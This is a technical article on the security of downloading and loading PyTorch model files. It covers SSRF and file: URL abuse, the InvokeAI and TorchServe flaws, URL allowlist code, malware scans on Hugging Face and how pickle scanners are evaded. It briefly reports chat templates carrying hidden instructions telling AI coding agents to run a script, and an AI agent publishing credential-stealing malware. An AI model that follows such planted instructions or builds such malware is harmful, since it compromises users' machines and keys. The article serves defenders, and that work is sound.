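Setting weights_only=True limits what the file can do when torch.load opens it. The attacks described next happen earlier, during the download, so the setting has no effect on them.

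### Requests to internal addresses

A company's web server can usually reach machines that outsiders can't, such as databases and staff tools. If a visitor enters http://10.0.0.5:8000/reports, the request comes from the company's server, so the firewall that would block the visitor lets it through. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery, or SSRF.

load_url limits the attacker somewhat. It sends only plain GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page, and it treats every reply as a checkpoint. An internal report isn't a valid checkpoint, so torch.load fails and the visitor normally sees an error instead of the report. But the request can still do harm in several ways:

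- Some internal tools restart a machine or delete a record in response to a GET request, and trust any request from inside the network.
- The errors differ. A refused connection, a "not found" reply and a failed unpickling tell the visitor which machines exist and what they run. If the website shows the full error text, pickle's message often includes the first character it couldn't interpret, which for a web page is "<".
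- With check_hash on, the error for a failed comparison contains the full SHA-256 hash of whatever the server received. A visitor who has guessed the contents of a short internal file could use the hash to confirm the guess.
- A finished download stays in the cache folder even if loading fails, so a reply that contains passwords remains on the disk.

Many cloud servers can request temporary keys to the company's cloud account from a metadata service at 169.254.169.254, an address that works only from the machine itself. Newer versions of these services require a special header or a preliminary request, and load_url sends neither. Older configurations accept a plain GET request, so a user who supplies a URL at this address could make load_url fetch the keys.

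A visitor can also waste the website's resources. load_url sets no time limit on the connection and no maximum size for the file. A remote server that sends a few bytes a minute can occupy one of the website's workers for hours, and one that never stops sending will eventually fill the disk.

### Addresses that don't lead to the web

An address begins with a scheme, such as https:, which determines how a program fetches it. load_url passes the address to urlopen, a function in Python's standard library, without looking at the scheme. According to Python's *urllib.request* documentation, urlopen accepts more than web addresses:

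| Scheme | Where the bytes come from |
|---|---|
| http:, https: | A web server |
| ftp: | A server that uses FTP, an older protocol for transferring files |
| file: | The disk of the machine running the program |
| data: | The address itself, which contains the file's contents |

A visitor who submits a `file:` URL can make `load_url` copy a file from the server's disk into the cache and load it. If the URL is `file:///srv/customers/4127/model.pth`, the website may evaluate another customer's private model and report the result. A visitor who has already uploaded a malicious pickle through a different form, perhaps disguised as a profile picture, can use a `file:` URL to make the server run it. Both attacks work even if a firewall blocks all outgoing connections.

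Most private files aren't checkpoints, so loading them fails, but a copy stays in the cache. The copy may also have looser permissions than the original. According to a comment in PyTorch's code, the download function avoids Python's usual temporary files because of their "restrictive file permissions". If the cache folder is on a shared disk, other accounts may be able to open the copy of a settings file that only the web application could read.

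A `data:` address contains the data itself, so it doesn't need a server or a file. The 35-byte date pickle from the previous section fits into an address of about 60 characters, and a harmful pickle needn't be much longer.

In a discussion on Python's bug tracker, one of Python's developers says that urlopen supports file: addresses "by design" and that a web application has to validate the addresses it passes to the function. This is reasonable, since many programs have good reasons to open local files. But programmers often don't know that they have to validate addresses. Debian's *urlopen.py*, a sample file from the Python security checker Bandit, includes a warning that people often overlook the ability to open file: addresses.

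Refusing addresses that start with `file:` isn't enough. Until 2019, Python also accepted `local_file:`, an alternative name that came from how the library organised its code. Python Security's *urllib module local_file:// scheme* explains that attackers could use it to bypass programs that blocked only `file:`. The developers removed it in updates such as Python 3.7.4. A developer in another discussion on Python's bug tracker recommended checking that the scheme is HTTP or HTTPS. That check would have blocked `local_file:` even before anyone had reported it.

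### Redirects

Suppose the company now accepts only https addresses on a single host, models.example. A web server can answer a request with a redirect, which gives the program a different address to fetch, and urlopen follows redirects automatically. If a page on models.example redirects to http://10.0.0.5:8000/reports, the first address passes the company's check, and urlopen then sends a request to the second, which the company hasn't checked.

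An attacker can sometimes do this without controlling models.example. Many websites have pages that redirect to any address included in the link, for example to count clicks or to return people to the page they were on before they logged in.

According to Python's documentation, urlopen raises an error if a redirect leads to an address that isn't HTTP, HTTPS or FTP, so a redirect can't lead to a local file. The developer who defended file: support explained that redirects are treated differently because the remote server chooses their target, while the program or its user chooses the original address. In the company's case, though, the user who chooses the original address is the attacker.

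The documentation doesn't describe any check on the host, so a redirect can lead from a public server to a private one, or from encrypted HTTPS to plain HTTP, where a network attacker can change the file.

Redirects can also leak credentials. If a programmer uses Python's add_header method to attach an access token to a request, Python also sends the token to the redirect's target. Using add_unredirected_header instead prevents this. load_url adds only a header that identifies the program, so the danger applies to people who write their own downloader for a private model store.

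### A file name chosen by the user

Some websites let visitors name their uploads, and a programmer might pass that name to `load_url` as `file_name`. `load_url` doesn't check the name, so one containing `..` can point outside the cache folder, and one starting with a slash makes Python ignore the cache folder.

If the file already exists, load_url skips the download and loads the existing file, which gives the visitor the same access to local checkpoints as a file: address. If it doesn't, load_url writes the download to that path, provided the folder exists and the application is allowed to write to it.

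The visitor normally can't replace an existing file this way, because load_url would load that file instead. But a new file can be just as harmful. Python automatically runs certain files at startup if they are in the right folder, and a nightly training job may load whatever checkpoint has the expected name. Checking the URL doesn't help, because the visitor supplies the file name separately. The website should generate its own file name and keep the visitor's choice only as a label on the page.

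### InvokeAI's installation endpoint

InvokeAI, a program for generating images, had nearly the same flaw as the imaginary website. It lets users install new models through a web interface. One endpoint, an address to which other programs can send requests, accepted the URL of a model, downloaded the file and opened it with torch.load. Anyone who could reach the endpoint could run code on the machine by supplying the URL of a malicious file.

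The flaw is CVE-2024-12029. NVD's *CVE-2024-12029 Detail* (2025) lists versions 5.3.1 to 5.4.2 as affected and version 5.4.3 as the fix. OSV's *CVE-2024-12029* (2025), from a database of flaws in open-source software, also lists releases back to the earliest, apparently because the entry has no known starting point. This doesn't show that anyone tested the old versions, but anyone who has one has no good reason to assume it's safe.

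The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, where 9.0 and above is critical. The score is so high partly because an attacker needed no login and no help from a user. OffSec's *CVE-2024-12029* (2025) reports that Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks, includes one for this flaw. It also gives an EPSS score of 61%, a statistical estimate of the chance that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days.

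The function at fault, read_checkpoint_meta, called torch.load with PyTorch's "meta" device, which keeps the tensors' shapes but not their values. InvokeAI apparently needed only a description of the file at this stage, perhaps to identify the type of model. But PyTorch has to run the pickle even to get the tensors' names and shapes, so this call was enough to trigger the attack.

InvokeAI already had a malware scanner that could have examined the file first. The function had an argument called scan, which was False by default. OffSec's comparison of the code before and after the fix shows two important changes:

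- The scan argument is now True by default.
- InvokeAI refuses the file if the scanner itself fails. The old code rejected a file only if the scanner reported an infection, so a file that made the scanner fail could have passed.

The call to torch.load still doesn't set weights_only. With PyTorch versions before 2.6, the fix therefore depends entirely on the scanner detecting a malicious file. With 2.6 or later, torch.load's default adds a restriction, which applies here because InvokeAI calls torch.load directly rather than through load_url.

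The changes also don't limit where the file can come from. Besides the update, OffSec recommends a list of trusted sources, restricted access to the endpoint and `weights_only=True`. These would be useful even if the scanner were excellent, because it examines a file only after the server has made the request, so an SSRF attack can succeed even if the scanner rejects the file.

### TorchServe's allowlist that admitted everything

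TorchServe, the model server that also had the Zip Slip flaw, has a setting called allowed_urls that lists patterns for permitted addresses. TorchServe is supposed to fetch models only from addresses that match one of these patterns, but the default pattern matched every address.

Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, reported this flaw, now CVE-2023-43654, to the maintainers at Amazon and Meta in July 2023. Restricted unpickling would not have prevented it, because a TorchServe model archive contains ordinary Python code for preparing inputs and running the model. TorchServe runs this code by design, so its safety depends on which archives it accepts.

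Two other defaults made the open list much more dangerous. TorchServe's management interface, which is used to add models, required no login and accepted connections from other machines. The documentation wrongly described the interface as reachable only from the same machine, and the start-up script for the Docker container printed a local address. An administrator who followed the installation guide could therefore let anyone on the internet install a model from any address, while believing that the interface was private.

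The management interface answers an empty request with a distinctive error message. To count the exposed servers, Oligo searched for that message on Censys, a search engine for machines on the internet, and found thousands. Oligo's own scanner found "tens of thousands of IP addresses", some belonging to Fortune 500 companies.

These figures show how many addresses exposed the management interface, which is the harder part of the attack to arrange. The number of servers an attacker could have taken over may be lower, because one server can have several addresses and some administrators may have restricted allowed_urls while leaving the interface open. But administrators who left one default unchanged probably left the other unchanged too.

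PyTorch's developers rated the flaw "high", while Oligo's researchers rated it "critical", according to SecurityWeek's *Critical TorchServe Flaws Could Expose AI Infrastructure of Major Companies*. OSV's *CVE-2023-43654* (2023) now gives it the maximum severity score of 10.0 and lists versions 0.1.0 to 0.8.1 as affected.

Part of the disagreement is about who should make the setting safe. The advisory says that users can load a model from any URL they like and are "responsible for configuring" the list. On this view, TorchServe worked as intended. The maintainers have a point, because they can't know which model store a company uses, and a list that permitted nothing would have stopped many existing installations from loading their models. But Oligo found that the documentation put allowed_urls under "performance tuning", where few people would look for a security setting, so it's hard to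 hold users responsible for configuring it safely.

They also disagreed about whether the problem was solved. A Meta spokesperson told SecurityWeek that patches in August 2023 had made the attack "moot". The August release, 0.8.2, fixed one of the other flaws Oligo had reported, but it only added a warning for this one, shown to users who kept the default list. According to Oligo's timeline, Meta didn't restrict the management interface until 2 October. That change made a default installation much harder to attack from outside, but TorchServe still accepted any URL from someone who could reach the interface.

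### A refused file that stayed on the disk

Setting allowed_urls didn't fully solve the problem either. In July 2024, the maintainers disclosed a way to bypass the list, CVE-2024-35198, which the security company Kroll had reported. NVD's *CVE-2024-35198 Detail* describes two mistakes that together made the bypass possible. When an address contained characters such as two dots, the check failed to stop TorchServe from downloading the file into its model store, the folder of models it can run. And TorchServe applied the list only to requests that contained a URL.

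An attacker could therefore get a forbidden file loaded with two requests. The first gave a forbidden address, and the file reached the model store even though the list should have blocked it. The second gave only the file's name, so TorchServe had no URL to check and loaded the file of that name from its store.

load_url's hash comparison has a similar weakness with cached files. In both programs, the check protects the download, and later code assumes that anything in the folder has passed it.

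OSV's *GHSA-wxcx-gg9c-fwp2* (2024) gives this flaw a severity score of 9.8 and lists every release before 0.11.0 as affected. Version 0.11.0 rejects URLs containing ".." before downloading anything. Amazon's ready-made containers for its SageMaker and EKS services weren't affected.

TorchServe's later defaults are much safer. According to PyTorch's page for the project, TorchServe now requires an access token and turns off the functions for adding and removing models unless an administrator enables them. But the page also says that nobody actively maintains TorchServe now and that no security patches are planned. An automated report on Ecosyste.ms shows that the maintainers had archived its code by August 2025. Companies that still use TorchServe can install the last release, but they shouldn't expect fixes for flaws found later.

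### What a URL allowlist has to do

These cases suggest what a program should check before it fetches a model from an address that a user supplied.

It should start by splitting the address into its parts, because checks on the raw text are easy to fool. Suppose a program accepts any address that contains the text "https://models.example". All of these would pass:

| Address | Where it leads |
|---|---|
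| https://models.example.attacker.example/a.pth | A subdomain of attacker.example |
| https://models.example@attacker.example/a.pth | attacker.example, since the part before the @ is a user name |
| https://attacker.example/a.pth?from=https://models.example | attacker.example, which can ignore everything after the question mark |

Patterns of the kind that TorchServe uses have another trap. In a pattern, a dot stands for any character. Oligo Security's advice to TorchServe users includes the sample pattern https://torchserve.pytorch.org/.*, which also matches an address on torchserve-pytorch.org, a different domain that anyone could register if it were free. Writing each dot in the host name as \. solves this, but comparing the whole host name with a list is simpler:

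```python
from urllib.parse import urlsplit

ALLOWED_HOSTS = {"models.example"}

def check_url(url):
    parts = urlsplit(url)
    if parts.scheme != "https" or parts.netloc not in ALLOWED_HOSTS:
        raise ValueError("address not permitted")
    return parts.geturl()
```

Here netloc is everything between the two slashes and the start of the path, including any user name or port number. Requiring an exact match rejects all three addresses in the table, as well as attempts to reach an unusual port on the right host. The function returns an address rebuilt from the parts it checked, and the rest of the program should use only that version. If one piece of code checks the original text and another parses it again, they may arrive at different destinations.

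The program has to apply the same check to every redirect. Python makes this fairly easy, because a programmer can replace the part of urlopen that handles redirects:

```python
from urllib.request import (
    HTTPRedirectHandler, build_opener, install_opener)

class CheckedRedirects(HTTPRedirectHandler):
    def redirect_request(self, req, fp, code, msg, headers, newurl):
        return super().redirect_request(
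            req, fp, code, msg, headers, check_url(newurl))

install_opener(build_opener(CheckedRedirects))
```

Since load_url calls urlopen, the new check also covers its redirects, but the first address still needs its own call to check_url. The replacement affects every part of the program that uses urlopen, so an unrelated feature may stop working if it depends on redirects to other hosts. Large download sites often redirect to separate storage servers, which the list must also include. This can make the list much broader than its author intended.

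### Refusing private addresses

A host name doesn't show which machine it leads to. Whoever controls a domain can point it to any numerical address, including 10.0.0.5 or 169.254.169.254. If the evaluation website accepts only a short list of trusted hosts, an attacker would first have to take over one of those domains. But the website may want to accept models from anywhere on the public internet, in which case a visitor can register a domain, point it to an internal machine and pass every check on the text of the address.

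Such a program has to look up the host's IP address and refuse it if it belongs to a private network, the machine itself or the range that includes the metadata service. One name can have several addresses, in both IPv4 and IPv6, and the program has to check them all.

The program must then connect to the address it checked. If it passes the name to urlopen instead, urlopen looks the name up again, and the attacker's domain can resolve to a public address the first time and a private one the second, which is called DNS rebinding. Avoiding this in Python takes some care, because the program has to connect to a fixed IP address while still checking that the server's HTTPS certificate matches the name.

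It's often easier to block private addresses outside the program, with a firewall or a proxy (a server that makes requests on behalf of others). A firewall rule applies when the program connects, so a second lookup can't get around it. Python's urlopen automatically uses any proxy set in the usual environment variables, so load_url needs no changes. Neither method stops file: and data: addresses, which don't use the network, so the program still has to check the scheme.

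### Deleting refused files

The TorchServe bypass shows why a program should finish checking an address before it downloads anything from it. Some checks, such as a hash comparison or a malware scan, need the file itself. Until the file passes those checks, the program should keep it where no other request can load it.

A programmer using load_url can create a new temporary folder for each request, pass it as model_dir, and delete it afterwards, even if the file fails to load. This prevents later requests from finding the file by name and removes any internal reply saved by an SSRF attempt. However, the server must download the same model again each time someone requests it.

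### An allowed host is not a trusted publisher

An allowlist of hosts can guarantee that a file came from a particular website, but many websites publish files from anyone who opens an account. Oligo's sample list for TorchServe also includes https://s3.amazonaws.com/.*, though Oligo advises replacing the addresses as needed. That host is part of Amazon's storage service, where PyTorch keeps official weights in a folder called pytorch and other customers keep their files in other folders on the same host. A company that copied the sample unchanged would accept a model from anyone with an Amazon account.

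Model hubs have the same problem. While working on TorchServe, Oligo's researchers uploaded a model with a malicious configuration file to Hugging Face. They report that Hugging Face didn't scan this type of file, and that they stopped there to avoid harming anyone. A server with Hugging Face on its allowlist would have downloaded their model from an approved host, over HTTPS, with a valid certificate.

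The company can narrow the list to one publisher's folder, such as https://hub.example/acme/. Without the final slash, the rule would also admit somebody else's folder called acme-models. The program also has to refuse paths that contain two dots in a row, including the encoded form %2e%2e. An address such as https://hub.example/acme/../stranger/a.pth starts with the right folder, but a server may resolve it to the stranger's folder.

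Even an allowed folder may hold a malicious file if an attacker has taken over the publisher's account. Asking the visitor to supply a hash along with the URL doesn't help, since an attacker can compute the correct hash of a malicious file. The evaluation website can't limit itself to a few publishers, because its purpose is to test models from unknown publishers. An allowlist can stop its server from accessing the internal network and the local disk, but the website must still treat every file it receives as potentially malicious.

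## How often are malicious model files found, and do scanners catch them?

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found malicious files in five of them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the five had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. There were probably fewer victims than the title suggests, because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

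All five repositories held files in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files. That is the fairer denominator, and it gives a rate of about one in 45,000.

gguf-radar, the tool that Düzgün released with the results, looks for bytes hidden inside a GGUF file and for tampering with its chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. A search of this kind can't find instructions in a pickle, harmful Python files stored beside the weights, or weights that someone has trained to misbehave. It also misses anything that Hugging Face had already taken down. For users of load_url, the five files were no danger, since PyTorch doesn't read GGUF.

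### Scans of pickle files

The best recent figures for pickle come from *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), which examined 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Of these, 105,000 were on Hugging Face and the rest were on ModelScope and Kaggle. About 93% were PyTorch models. The paper's program, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in isolation, records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server, and compares them with 195 patterns typical of attacks.

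ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models from that site. Ali and Case describe only two of them as real-world malware. They note that Hugging Face attracts security researchers as well as attackers, so many of the other 39 were probably tests and demonstrations. They continued the scan until 19 August and found 105 malicious models among another 224,164, again including two that were real-world malware. Across both periods, four of about 329,000 models were real-world malware, or about one in 82,000.

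| Scan | When | What it covered | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Models Are Codes* | 2024 | More than 705,000 models | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Ali and Case | March to May 2026 | 105,000 models on Hugging Face | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, continued | Until August 2026 | 224,164 models on Hugging Face | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Düzgün | 26 November 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | 5 | 1 in 45,000 |

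The oldest scan in the table, from *Models Are Codes* (2024), searched a copy of Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models. Of these, 76 used pickle or a close relative, and 15 used a feature of the Keras library that lets a model include custom code. The scans in the table used different methods and different definitions of a malicious file, so their rates don't show that malicious uploads have become more common since then.

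These counts are also too low. Ali and Case ran four ordinary scanners on 10,000 of their models, and together the scanners flagged 565. After inspecting these by hand, they confirmed eight as malicious, of which ModelShield had caught five. If it caught the same share everywhere, the true number in the first scan would be about 66 instead of 41, though eight files are too few for more than a rough guess. The other 557 flagged models were false alarms, so a warning alone meant about a 1.4% chance that a model was malicious.

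Only some of the 41 models are relevant to someone calling load_url. Nine were PyTorch files. Five of those did something malicious during loading, and the other four did so only when someone used the model.

The share of model repositories that still contain pickle files depends on which ones are counted. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 9.3%. New models have apparently moved to other formats, while older ones, which load_url often fetches, are still in use.

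A rate per repository is also a poor measure of the risk per download, because attackers try to attract attention. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of an OpenAI release that reached the site's list of trending models and had more than 200,000 downloads before it was removed. Its payload was a Python file, loader.py, that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines.

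### Where recent attackers put their code

The largest campaign in the Malspark scan came from an account called Mir2k, which uploaded two "uncensored" language models on 22 and 24 November. Each file contained a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer, placed after the last tensor, where the software that runs GGUF models never reads. On 26 November, the account changed both chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command. A user who ran the command would extract and start the hidden program. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), anyone who downloaded the files before that day received the program without the command that starts it.

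The other three repositories belonged to an account called timdedid. Their templates contained hidden instructions telling AI coding agents to download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that another site, Ollama, was still offering a model file with the same SHA-256 hash as one of the malicious files.

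A campaign that the security company JFrog reported on 24 November concerns load_url. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. An AI agent, directed by someone whom JFrog couldn't identify, published a fake language model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. The main payload was in Python files that run if a user sets trust_remote_code=True, an option that lets a repository's own code run. The payload collected passwords and access keys from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The agent tested the model on itself 14 seconds after publishing it, and so leaked its own keys.

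The repository also contained the same payload in two pickle files, one in PyTorch's legacy format. Five hours later, the account published a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. ThreatRoundup advises readers to upgrade to PyTorch 2.6 or later, where the default weights_only=True blocks the two pickle files, but that default doesn't protect callers of load_url.

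The third campaign of the autumn used only accompanying code. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes 31 repositories that the company Pluto Security traced to seven accounts. They imitated small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from China, and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. The most popular one had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model, only a script that installed cryptocurrency mining software. It too needed trust_remote_code=True. load_url fetches a single file and ignores any Python code stored next to it, so it wouldn't have run the script.

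Hugging Face removed the first wave of these repositories after complaints, and 19 new ones appeared within days. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. Even that may be enough to keep such campaigns going, since publishing another fake model costs almost nothing.

An earlier imitation of Qwen2, from March 2026, is much closer to what a load_url user should worry about. It was one of the two pieces of real malware in Ali and Case's first scan. A model of its supposed size would need about 300 MB of weights, but the file was 10.2 kB. It held a pickle with a single function call, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. The attacker had packed it in PyTorch's old tar format, which the example file in load_url's documentation also uses. It was downloaded 108 times in three days. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised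 as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), every scanner on the site had either reported "No issue" or not yet processed the file. Rapid7, another security company, has found PyTorch files on Hugging Face that install remote-control software.

### How a good link turns bad

All these attackers had to persuade people to download something new. Taking over an address that programs already use avoids that problem, because load_url fetches whatever is there on the day of the call. The address can go bad in several ways:

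- A hijacker takes over the publisher's account and uploads a different file under the old name.
- A publisher deletes or renames an account, and the site lets someone else register the old name. Links to the publisher's models may then lead to the newcomer's files.
- A research group lets its domain expire, and a stranger buys it and gets a valid HTTPS certificate for it.
- A company deletes a storage bucket, a named container for files on a cloud service. If the service lets another customer create a bucket with the same name, that customer controls every old link to it.

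Only the hijacker has to break in; the others can wait for a name to become free and then look for tutorials, scripts and software packages that still mention it.

Mir2k's model files changed while their address stayed the same, although the account did not change hands. On the day the first model was uploaded, its chat template contained no command. Four days later, the template in the same repository included instructions for people to start the hidden program. A check therefore covers only the version examined, while a typical download link gives the newest one. ThreatRoundup recommends requesting a specific revision from Hugging Face instead.

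### How a scanner reads a pickle

A pickle scanner tries to find malicious code without running it. PickleScan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, reads a pickle's instructions much as Python's disassembler does and notes every function or class they import. It then compares those names with a list of dangerous ones.

In the date pickle, for instance, the scanner would find one import, datetime.date. In the "hello world" example from Python's documentation, it would find the function that passes commands to the operating system, which is on every scanner's list. PickleScan labels such an import "dangerous". It also has a list of some harmless names, and it labels any name on neither list "suspicious".

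Finding the names can be hard. GLOBAL is followed directly by the name to import, but a newer instruction, STACK_GLOBAL, takes the name from the stack, so the scanner has to track what earlier instructions put there. A third kind of import uses a number, which Python looks up in a table of registered names, and earlier instructions in the same pickle can change that table. Qin and colleagues built two test files that use this method to reach a dangerous function. ModelScan, a scanner from Protect AI, read both files and reported nothing. PickleScan flagged both without identifying the function they would call, only because it didn't recognise the module that manages the table.

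### Three flaws in PickleScan

A scanner also has to open each file in the same way as PyTorch. If the two disagree about what the file contains, the scanner can approve one thing while PyTorch loads another. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three flaws in PickleScan, and two of them came from disagreements of this sort:

- File type. PickleScan used the file's extension to decide how to read it, while PyTorch looks at the contents. If someone gave an ordinary pickle a PyTorch extension, the scanner stopped with an error, but PyTorch could still load the file.
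- Damaged archives. A zip archive stores a checksum, a short number for detecting accidental damage, for each file inside it. PickleScan failed if a checksum was wrong. PyTorch skips that check and loads the archive anyway.
- Incomplete matching. PickleScan compared the full name of a module with its list. It didn't recognise a module inside a forbidden package, so it reported the import as "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

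JFrog reported the three flaws on 29 June 2025 and rated the severity of each at 9.3 out of 10. The maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September. The user still gets a warning with the third flaw, but such warnings are so common that people soon learn to ignore them. Qin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had put a "caution" label on 2,998 of 8,859 popular pickle files, about a third.

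Updating PickleScan fixes these disagreements, but a new file format or a change in PyTorch can create others. JFrog therefore advises organisations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. InvokeAI adopted a similar rule.

### How scanners perform in tests

Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones, along with a new scanner of their own, DITTO:

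| Scanner | Files it could read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner couldn't read, which makes PickleScan look better than it is. The collection includes seven malicious files packaged in ways that scanners aren't built to handle, and none of the three older scanners could open any of them.

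PickleScan's perfect score also depends on the age of the attacks. Ali and Case tried it on an established collection of 84 malicious files, and it caught 79. It caught only 23 of the 41 malicious models in their own scan of new uploads. ModelScan caught 75 of the older files and 12 of the new ones. Part of the drop comes from compressed formats that neither scanner opens. Among the nine PyTorch files, which matter most for load_url, PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan two. Scanners probably also do better on the older files because their developers can study published examples and add the names in them to the scanners' lists.

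The two teams got very different results for Fickling, a scanner from the security company Trail of Bits. Qin and colleagues report that it missed about 1% of the malicious files it could read. In Ali and Case's test, it detected two of 84, because it failed on PyTorch's archive formats. The teams may have run it or counted its errors differently. Both found many false alarms, with Fickling flagging almost every harmless model in one test and every one in the other.

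Attackers can also test a file against the public scanners before uploading it. Ali and Case collected 15 published variants of an attack, most of which replace a well-known dangerous function with a less familiar one. ModelScan caught 7 of them and PickleScan caught 11. *ShadowPickle* (2026) combined its own hiding technique with other published attacks, and neither scanner flagged any of the combinations the paper reports. The paper attributes this to the scanners' incomplete lists of dangerous names.

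Hugging Face runs several scanners and shows the most severe result, which should help when one scanner misses something, but not when none of them supports the file's format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports uploading two malicious files in the Skops format, which is used for models made with the scikit-learn library. No scanner on the site supported Skops, and Hugging Face labelled both files "Safe".

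Its "unsafe" label has been unreliable too. Qin and colleagues found 21 popular files with this label, inspected them by hand, and judged them all harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in pictures. Their pickles import getattr, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. YOLO uses it to rebuild the model, but an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous.

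DITTO is meant to tell these uses apart. It follows a pickle's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, works out what arguments each imported function would receive, and gives a summary to a language model, which assesses whether the file only rebuilds a model. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker might write text into the pickle to mislead the language model. One such attempt failed, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated one could succeed.

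ModelShield monitors what a model does, which avoids the problem of names. It raised no false alarms on the older collection's 252 harmless files, but it caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. Of the 37 it missed, 23 did no harm when run, and most of these just printed a message. These misses may not count as failures, but whoever wrote the files could have put a harmful command in the same place. ModelShield can also miss code that waits for a certain date or needs a package that the test machine lacks.

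Monitoring a program as it runs can also produce false alarms. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to trace models as they load. According to Ali and Case, 84% of the models flagged were harmless, because the tracing method couldn't distinguish an attack from PyTorch's own activity.

### Forbidden names and permitted names

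Most scanners rely on a denylist, a list of names that a pickle must not import. A complete list would need every function that could do harm, directly or by calling something else, in Python and in every package a user might have installed. Nobody has such a list, and each new package can add to it. An attacker needs to find only one harmful function missing from the list. Kellas and colleagues got past two leading scanners with two test models, one using functions missing from the lists and the other reaching forbidden functions indirectly.

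If a denylist omits a harmful function, the scanner approves a bad file that uses it, and perhaps nobody notices. Omitting a harmless function from an allowlist makes the loader refuse a good file, and the user notices and complains. An allowlist also doesn't need updating each time someone discovers a new way to run a command.

The drawback is that many good files are refused. By default, Fickling permits only a few of Python's own types, so it flags nearly every real model and its warnings do little to distinguish malicious files from safe ones. The list of permitted types can be much longer if it is written for files from a known library, as PyTorch's is for its own tensors. Kellas and colleagues go further and work out a separate list for each library.

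JFrog argues that strict allowlists slow people down and tempt them to switch the protection off, while a denylist works well if a research team keeps it up to date. JFrog sells a scanner, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument has some merit. Most attackers are not inventive, and PickleScan caught 94% of the malicious files in the older collection.

PickleScan is also fast, taking about a fifth of a second per file on a laptop in Qin and colleagues' test. At that speed, it could scan one file from each of Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories in about eight days, not counting download time. DITTO would need more than five months. A hub can scan each upload and remove the obvious malware before many people download it, even though it can't ask every publisher to abandon pickle immediately.

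Scanning protects a load_url user only if the hub removes or blocks the file. Hugging Face shows its warnings on a web page, but load_url requests only the file, so it downloads files marked "unsafe" the same way as those marked "safe". If the URL points to a research group's own server, it's quite possible that no scanner has checked the file.

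## How much protection does restricted unpickling give?

A user can ignore a scanner's warning and load the file anyway. Restricted unpickling builds an allowlist into the loader, so a file that needs anything not on the list fails to load. PyTorch has offered it since version 1.13, released in 2022, as weights_only=True. It blocks the kind of pickle that attackers normally upload, but one researcher has found two serious flaws in it, and it also blocks many harmless files.

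### A smaller pickle machine

When weights_only is on, torch.load runs the file on PyTorch's own version of the pickle machine instead of Python's. In version 2.6.0, PyTorch's machine accepts 34 instructions, about half of Python's set. It works through the file like this:

1. PyTorch reads the next instruction and stops with an error if it isn't one of the 34.
2. For GLOBAL, it looks up the name from the file in the allowlist. If the name is there, it puts the matching function or class on the stack. Otherwise it stops with an error.
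3. For an instruction that calls a function or creates an object, it checks that the function or class is on the allowlist.
4. For BUILD, which fills in an object's contents, it checks that the object is a tensor, an OrderedDict or another permitted type.
5. For STOP, it returns the object on top of the stack.

The lookup in step 2 never imports a module, so a file can't trigger a module's start-up code either.

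The 35-byte date pickle fails at its first instruction, with the message that datetime.date "was not an allowed global by default". If a programmer adds datetime.date to the list, loading stops at the third instruction, INT. This is an old way of writing whole numbers as text, and it isn't one of the 34 allowed instructions. The "hello world" pickle from Python's documentation fails because it names a function in the os module. PyTorch blocks os and three other system modules, even if a programmer tries to allow something from them.

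The smaller machine lacks several instructions that help attackers. It has no POP, which can discard the result of an extra call. It also lacks STACK_GLOBAL and the numbered imports that ModelScan failed to detect, so every import must appear as a plain name after GLOBAL.

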